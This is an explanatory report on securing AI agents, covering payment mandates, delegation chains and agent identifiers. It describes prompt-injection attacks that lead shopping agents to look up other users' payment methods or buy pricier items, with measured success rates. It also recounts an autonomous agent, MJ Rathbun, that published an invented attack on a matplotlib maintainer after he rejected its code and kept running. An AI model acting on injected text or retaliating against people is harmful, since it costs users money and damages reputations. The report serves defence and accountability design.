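These launches don't show how much people use the protocols. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they had to build their own. Google's published samples also use imitation payment companies, so developers can try AP2 without moving money.

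An approved agent can still buy the wrong thing, even when the user's permission is recorded. Mastercard's separate Verifiable Intent system produces proof of what a user authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that this proof helps to resolve a dispute afterwards but does not stop the purchase.

### Vague instructions

"Running shoes for under $120" does not identify a specific product, so the agent chose which shoes to list in the mandate. The runner's protection therefore depends on her reading that list before she approves it.

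South and colleagues recommend a similar step for tasks other than shopping. A user might tell an agent that it can edit files for a certain project but must stay out of the financial folders. An AI model turns this into an exact list of folders, the user corrects the list, and ordinary software enforces it. The software will block the agent from a forbidden folder even if the agent misunderstands the instruction. But a user can miss a small mistake in a long list, and hostile text could influence the model that writes the list.

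Asking the user to approve every step would not solve this. South gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds, and an analyst who had to confirm each one would soon approve them without looking. South suggests setting limits in advance and asking only about unusual or risky actions.

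AP2 has a similar fallback. If a shop isn't sure what the runner wants, it can require her to confirm the order herself. That protects her from a bad guess, but she wouldn't see the request until breakfast, and the price might have gone back up by then.

### Replayed mandates and double spending

Researchers found ways to reuse mandates in AP2's first version. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences, including linking each payment to one order. An agent that signs too many orders itself is a harder case.

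Suppose both permitted shops cut the price to $112 at 3 a.m., and hostile text leads the agent to buy from each. Both orders are within the limit and pass the shops' checks, so the runner could wake up having bought two pairs of shoes for $224. Under AP2, the agent is not to sign a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first, and ordinary code, not the AI model, is meant to enforce this. The wallet can catch the mistake more easily because it sees both payments. AP2 allows the wallet to refuse the second payment but does not require it to.

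A wallet that tracks spending can still allow overspending if two requests arrive together. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Authority* that both requests might read the same unspent balance and both go through. Their company, ChainIT, offers a system that reserves the money before authorising each payment. This gives them a commercial interest in describing the problem, but the problem is real for any shared budget.

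Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and scored each from 0 to 10. They averaged a standard measure of severity with a measure of how much the agent's own features, such as memory and autonomy, make the threat worse, then reduced the result slightly because they were scoring demonstrations, not attacks on real customers. Eight scored at least 7, which counts as high. Replaying a mandate scored 6.3 where one agent does the shopping and 6.7 where several share the work, since they can all present the same mandate at once. Feeding the agent false information before anyone signs scored 7.2. These scores are expert judgements about severity and are little guide to how often such attacks will happen.

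### Chains of sub-agents

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent. For example, the patient's agent could ask a calendar agent to find her a free afternoon. The clinic would then need to know whether the second agent also has her permission. AP2 version 0.2 does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a record of every step in the chain. Each entry names who delegated, who received the authority, when, and for what. The clinic would make seven checks:

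- The steps are in the right order in time.
- The clinic trusts whoever issued each entry.
- The agent that received authority at one step is the one that passed it on at the next.
- No step grants more than the previous one allowed.
- The request respects any extra restrictions.
- The signatures are valid, if the steps have their own.
- The chain meets the clinic's own rules, such as a maximum length.

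If the patient's agent had authorised the calendar agent only to view appointments, the clinic would refuse the calendar agent's request to move one. However, the proposal makes both the record and the separate signatures optional. Without those signatures, the clinic has to trust that the issuer of the final token recorded the earlier steps honestly.

A chain that was valid when the agents created it can also be out of date by the time they use it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that a sub-agent can carry on after the main agent has changed its plan or, if a confirmation gets lost, retry an action that has already succeeded. If the patient decides to keep her original appointment, a sub-agent that hasn't heard about it may still move it, using her signature as proof of permission. The clinic can reduce this risk by checking that the permission hasn't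 been cancelled just before it makes the change, not only when the agent first connects.

### Agents misled by hostile text

An agent with a valid, current mandate can still choose badly because of something it read. AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and try to limit the damage instead. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested AP2's first version and found that its signatures do not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. The evidence is thin, because the test was ten attempts at one task, buying basketball shoes.

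Louck and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests. They put hostile text in product descriptions, which a shop controls, and tried three attacks on the Google models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| What the text contains | What the agent does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Looks up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| An instruction | Builds a basket that differs from what the user saw | 56% |
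| A false or misleading claim about stock or a product's history | Chooses a more expensive product | 73.3% |

The third attack is the hardest to stop because the text contains no instructions to the agent. In the runner's case, a listing might claim that a $118 shoe has replaced an $85 one that is no longer available. If both are on her list, the agent could buy the more expensive pair without breaking any rule. The dispute documents would support the shop, since they show she approved that shoe at that price.

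This attack worked on all 17 Google models that the researchers tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so developers can apparently train models to resist it. But Louck and colleagues found that a model's price and maker don't reliably show whether it will resist the attack, so shoppers have no practical way to choose a safe one.

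Filling in the mandate's limits would reduce the harm. The sample agent in these tests is meant for purchases where the user is present, and it leaves the limits empty. AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. With the limits from the earlier example, the runner could lose no more than $119.99 on one order. The limits would not prevent the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists.

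The researchers also built a defence, A-VIP, which ties each payment lookup to the user who started the session and compares the basket with the listing the agent saw. In their tests, this blocked the first two attacks without blocking any honest purchases. For the third, A-VIP can only prompt the user to confirm spending she has not authorised. If she has set a budget, it doesn't prompt her about purchases within it, so the runner might still get the $118 pair.

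### What shops, banks and users gain

Before it sends the goods, a shop gets evidence that the customer approved the order, which it can use if she later denies having done so. The shop still does not have to accept agents. AP2 includes a standard reply for shops that don't support mandates, and a retailer like Amazon could refuse an agent even if its mandates are valid.

A bank can refuse a payment that exceeds the user's limit and can consider that an agent made the payment, but it cannot tell from a mandate whether hostile text influenced the agent's choice.

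The user can let an agent shop without giving it her password or full card number, and she can cap what a mistake costs her. But her approval becomes evidence against her, so she could lose a refund if she carelessly approves a request with a face scan. Wallets could help by showing the limits in plain words and making unusually broad ones harder to approve.

### Why a person in conversation sees none of this

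All of these credentials pass between pieces of software. If the patient's agent phones the clinic instead of using its website, the receptionist hears a voice claiming to act for the patient and cannot check a signature by ear. A landlord who reads an agent's email cannot check the credential either, unless his email program does so and shows him the result.

The European Commission accepts a credential as a way for an agent to disclose itself, but only if people can notice and understand it. A clinic's phone system could meet this condition by verifying the agent's delegation token and displaying "AI agent for a registered patient, may move appointments until Friday" on the receptionist's screen.

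The display should not reveal everything in the credential. A seller who sees that a buyer's agent may spend up to $120 has a good reason to ask for $119. The display need only show that the agent can agree to a purchase, and the software can reject any price above the limit.

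## Agent identifiers and the problem of the untraceable owner

In February 2026 an AI agent published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code. He knew that an AI had written the attack, so he would have learned nothing new from an AI label. The person running the agent took six days to come forward and has never given a name.

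### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in its profile, which suggested it ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents.

Shambaugh rejected the code because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. He had also reserved this task for beginners, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the incident. Writing up the task had taken him longer than doing it himself would have.

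The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding his territory. According to the first post in his series, which Longterm Wiki has copied, the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post, which suggests that the attack did some damage.

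The news site Ars Technica made things worse by publishing quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. On his website, The Shamblog, Shambaugh contrasts this incident, in which readers knew whom to blame, with his own case, in which nobody knew who was responsible for the agent.

### The search for the operator

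Shambaugh asked the public to help find the agent's operator, the person who had set it up and was running it. Robert Lehmann showed him how to analyse the account's activity on GitHub. According to the records, the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was running the account, but it did not identify the operator. The agent's busiest hours were a poor clue to where the operator lived, because it was often replying to other people and so followed their schedules.

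He also asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator could contact him anonymously, but had to include a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. That would show that they controlled the agent without revealing who they were.

The Decoder reported that the operator came forward in mid-February, called the project a "social experiment" and apologised. In a post copied in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh wrote that the operator told him they had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and had switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did. They usually sent it only five to ten words at a time, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.

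Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, a 20% chance that the operator directed it to, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator's version of events is weak evidence, because nobody can check it without knowing who the operator is or seeing the agent's full records. The agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent.

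The law may already hold such an operator responsible. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). But Shambaugh would still have to find the operator before he could sue. Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require systems that make agents traceable, especially where several companies' agents work together.

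### What an agent's identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each agent instance an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would combine a unique code with information about the instance, or links to it. A separate paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, adds ways to connect an agent to a responsible person and to report harm.

If MJ Rathbun had carried such an ID, it might have looked like this:

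| Part of the ID | What it would contain | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One code for the AI system and another for this instance | Anyone the agent deals with |
| System card | The system's tests and known weaknesses | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Incident record | Earlier complaints about the system or this instance | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Related agents | The agent that created this one, and any it has created | Investigators and affected services |
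| Operator | A link to a verified name | Only people with authority to look it up |

The company that hosts an agent for its users would normally issue the ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that an instance should keep its ID when a user reloads a saved conversation. If the user splits the conversation into two branches, each branch should get its own ID with a link to the original. A system retrained for a new purpose should get a new system code, because it may behave differently.

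The ID has to resist three kinds of fraud. An attacker could alter it on its way to the recipient, which encryption in transit prevents. An attacker could also invent an ID and claim that a trusted company issued it, which the issuer's digital signature prevents. Attaching a genuine ID to a different agent is harder to prevent, because the ID must be tied to what the agent sends, for example by a signed record attached to each message.

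To connect an agent to its operator, someone would check the operator's identity and link it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues stress that this does not require publishing the operator's name. They suggest a trusted intermediary, which could keep the name private until someone has a good reason to ask for it, but they leave open who may ask and what counts as a good reason.

Links between agents would help when one agent gives work to others. Suppose a fraudster's agent creates ten more agents, hosted by several companies, to make scam calls. A telephone company could record each calling agent's ID, and the police could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The fraudster could choose hosting companies that don't issue IDs, so the telephone company would have to refuse calls from agents without one.

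Incident reports would use the same codes. A website or person harmed by an agent, or another agent that witnessed the harm, could report the agent's ID. Someone would then need to filter out false reports and act on the rest. Chan and colleagues note that civil society groups already collect reports about AI, but that nothing commits governments or companies to respond. The operators of the AI Incident Database, for example, can preserve Shambaugh's story but have no authority to order anyone to switch off an agent.

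### What an identifier would have changed for Shambaugh

It is unclear who would have issued MJ Rathbun's ID, since the operator ran the agent themselves and used models from several companies. Chan and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that a user can combine two hosted models in their own system without either company detecting it. Each company could give an ID to its own part of the work, but neither ID would cover the whole agent.

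If GitHub had issued an ID when the operator opened the account, and an intermediary had checked the operator's name, Shambaugh could have reported the attack within hours. The intermediary could have passed his complaint to the operator without telling him who the operator was. Shambaugh would not have needed to study the agent's working hours or appeal to strangers.

However, a complaint might not have been enough. The agent had already told its operator about the angry reaction, and the operator replied only that it "should act more professional", then left it running. Someone would have needed the power to suspend the agent.

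GitHub can suspend an account without a new kind of ID, but an ID could allow the suspension to follow the agent to other websites or the operator to a new account. The ID would not have warned Shambaugh beforehand, because a new agent has no incident record. The operator might have read the agent's posts more carefully if their name had been on file, but there is no evidence yet on how much having a name on file deters people.

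### Wallets, company systems and registers

The European Union is building digital identity wallets, which are one possible way to verify an operator. The wallets are apps that hold people's credentials, such as proof of name or age. The European Commission accepts a wallet credential as one way for an agent to disclose itself.

Identity wallets could make the EU requirement to name an agent's principal more useful. An agent can state any name its operator types in, while a wallet credential shows that a public authority has checked the name. But Otsuka and colleagues, who surveyed identity standards in April 2026, note that the EU designed the wallets for citizens, not agents. If a woman runs three agents, her wallet can show that she is responsible for them but not which one sent a message, so each agent would still need its own identifier.

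In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to identify AI agents inside companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last or change with each task, and how companies should issue and revoke keys. NIST plans to build a demonstration with commercially available technology and publish a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received, and it invites further feedback on a rolling basis in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

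Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A company whose agents share a key may be unable to tell which of them deleted a customer's records. NIST's guide could help this company, because it can refuse to let unidentified agents onto its network. The guide would have helped Shambaugh less, because he was dealing with a stranger's agent on a public website.

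A government register could cover strangers too. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a law article that proposes one, based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. The article addresses agents that have no identifiable developer or deployer, and argues that every major theory of liability fails for them because there is nobody to hold responsible. The six parts of its scheme are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, tracing over the agent's lifetime, and suspension.

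The suspension power addresses what went wrong after the attack on Shambaugh, when the operator knew about the harm and left the agent running. Agents would be harder to register than aircraft, which are expensive, hard to hide and need somewhere to land. A hobbyist can start an agent in an evening and copy it in seconds.

No country appears to require ordinary users to register their agents yet. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) presents it as a step towards agents that serve their users and counter the power of large platforms, which is a different aim from tracing the operator of a harmful agent.

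### Agents that people run at home

Shambaugh wants rules on identification and ownership, but he acknowledges that safeguards at the major AI companies do not help with open models on personal computers. Someone can download such a model, remove any code that attaches an ID and run the agent without a hosting company.

The best reply is that a harmful agent usually has to use somebody else's service, and that service can ask for an ID wherever the agent's model runs. A telephone company can ask for one before connecting a call, and a bank can ask for one before making a large transfer. The agent MJ Rathbun proposed its code, commented and published its blog through GitHub, so an ID requirement there could have covered the whole incident, even if the operator had used only models running at home.

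This requirement works only if the service can recognise an agent. An operator can avoid it by registering as a human and letting the agent use the account. Chan and colleagues suggest that tests like CAPTCHAs could identify such agents for a time, but they expect AI to get better at passing them. MJ Rathbun was open about being an AI, so it would have been much easier to recognise than an agent posing as a person.

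Incident reports could help with agents run from home, since the people these agents deal with may be the only ones who see what the agents do. But a report about an agent without an ID might contain little more than an account name, which is roughly what Shambaugh had.

### Copies and fresh starts

An operator can also discard an ID once it has a bad record. MJ Rathbun's personality came largely from a text file of instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The operator could paste that file into a new agent and start with a clean record. Chan and colleagues want a new system code whenever the underlying model changes, so the operator would have changed codes each time they switched models, even without meaning to hide anything.

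The opposite problem is an ID that stays the same while the agent changes. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and Shambaugh thinks this one may have done so. If a website had checked the agent's record in January, it might have found a harmless coding assistant, but by February the agent could have been much more combative.

Attaching the incident record to the operator would solve part of this problem. An operator who deletes a badly behaved agent would keep the complaints on their record, just as a driver keeps a conviction after selling the car. The agent's own code would still help identify which copy caused the harm.

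An operator could still borrow somebody else's ID, though Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend one because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. Theft is more worrying, because an innocent user could be blamed for a stranger's spam and lack the expertise to show that the system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

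### Surveillance and anonymous speech

An agent that shows one permanent code everywhere would be as easy to track as one that always uses the same AgentKit wallet. If a man's agent ordered medicine, looked for a divorce lawyer and argued about politics, websites could connect the three activities without knowing his name. Advertisers could also use the code to find agents worth influencing, and criminals to find agents worth hijacking.

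The agent could show each website a different code, as personhood credentials do, so that only the intermediary could connect the codes. Websites would then have to send reports about a harmful agent to the intermediary. The intermediary's database would also become a target for hackers and for governments that want to know who uses an agent. The intermediary should therefore delete old links once there is no realistic chance that anyone will need them.

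The possibility of being named can harm some people. Suppose a nurse wants her agent to publish evidence that her hospital is hiding medical errors. The hospital could call the post defamatory and ask the intermediary for her name. If an accusation is enough to get it, she will probably stay silent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reduced anonymity can hinder whistleblowing, and conclude that binding agents to identities may not suit every use.

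A better rule would let anyone send a complaint through the intermediary but require a court order to reveal a name. The court could ask for evidence of serious harm and give the nurse a chance to object. Shambaugh's search suggests that sending a complaint could often be enough. He accepted anonymous contact and kept the clues he had found about the operator's location and background private because he did not want a witch hunt. The agent stopped anyway, so he would need the name only if he wanted compensation.

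### The cost for small developers

Like Cloudflare's list of signed agents, an ID requirement could favour large companies over small developers. If large websites demanded an ID, a student might have to move her agent to a big hosting company or give it up. Chan and colleagues recognise this risk and point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated issuing the certificates websites need for secure connections. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents.

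This would make the code cheap, but it would not make the identity check cheap. Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a website without needing to know who the applicant is. An automated ID service could likewise confirm that the same person still controls an agent, which would help websites recognise the agent. But tracing a harmful operator would require checking the operator's name. In the EU, a student could perhaps prove her name in a minute with her identity wallet. Elsewhere, she might have to send a passport scan to a private company.

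The proposed six-part register would require operators to show that they can pay for damage. This makes sense for an agent that moves millions of dollars, but an insurance premium could end a hobby project that only corrects spelling mistakes.

### When to require an identifier

Governments and websites could leave IDs voluntary, require them for certain actions, or require them for every agent:

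| Scheme | Which agents have an ID | What happens to the others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Those whose operators benefit from recognition | Nothing | Careless and dishonest operators have little reason to join |
| Conditional | Those that do something risky, such as making large payments or contacting strangers | Websites limit what they can do | Agents can pose as people |
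| Compulsory | All of them, if everyone obeys | Authorities penalise their operators | Authorities must first find the operators, and honest users lose the most privacy |

A voluntary scheme would probably have missed the agent MJ Rathbun, because its operator kept it away from their personal accounts and had nothing to gain from registering it. Voluntary systems can spread if popular software favours them. Secure web connections spread this way when browsers began to warn people about websites that lacked them, although no central authority forced websites to adopt them.

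A compulsory scheme could achieve the most but would be the hardest to enforce. A student would have to register her spelling agent, while a fraudster who runs a model at home could ignore the law until someone traced the fraudster's agent by other means.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with conditional IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They would still let agents without an ID use a service, perhaps with tighter limits. This seems best for now, because it puts the burden on the agents most likely to harm a stranger and lets websites measure whether IDs help.

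GitHub could try this with code contributions. Anyone's agent could read public code without an ID. An agent proposing changes to strangers' projects would need an operator whom GitHub could reach, or it might be limited to one proposal a week. Volunteers like Shambaugh could still refuse all agents, as matplotlib's policy already allows, and they would have somewhere to send a complaint if an agent retaliated.
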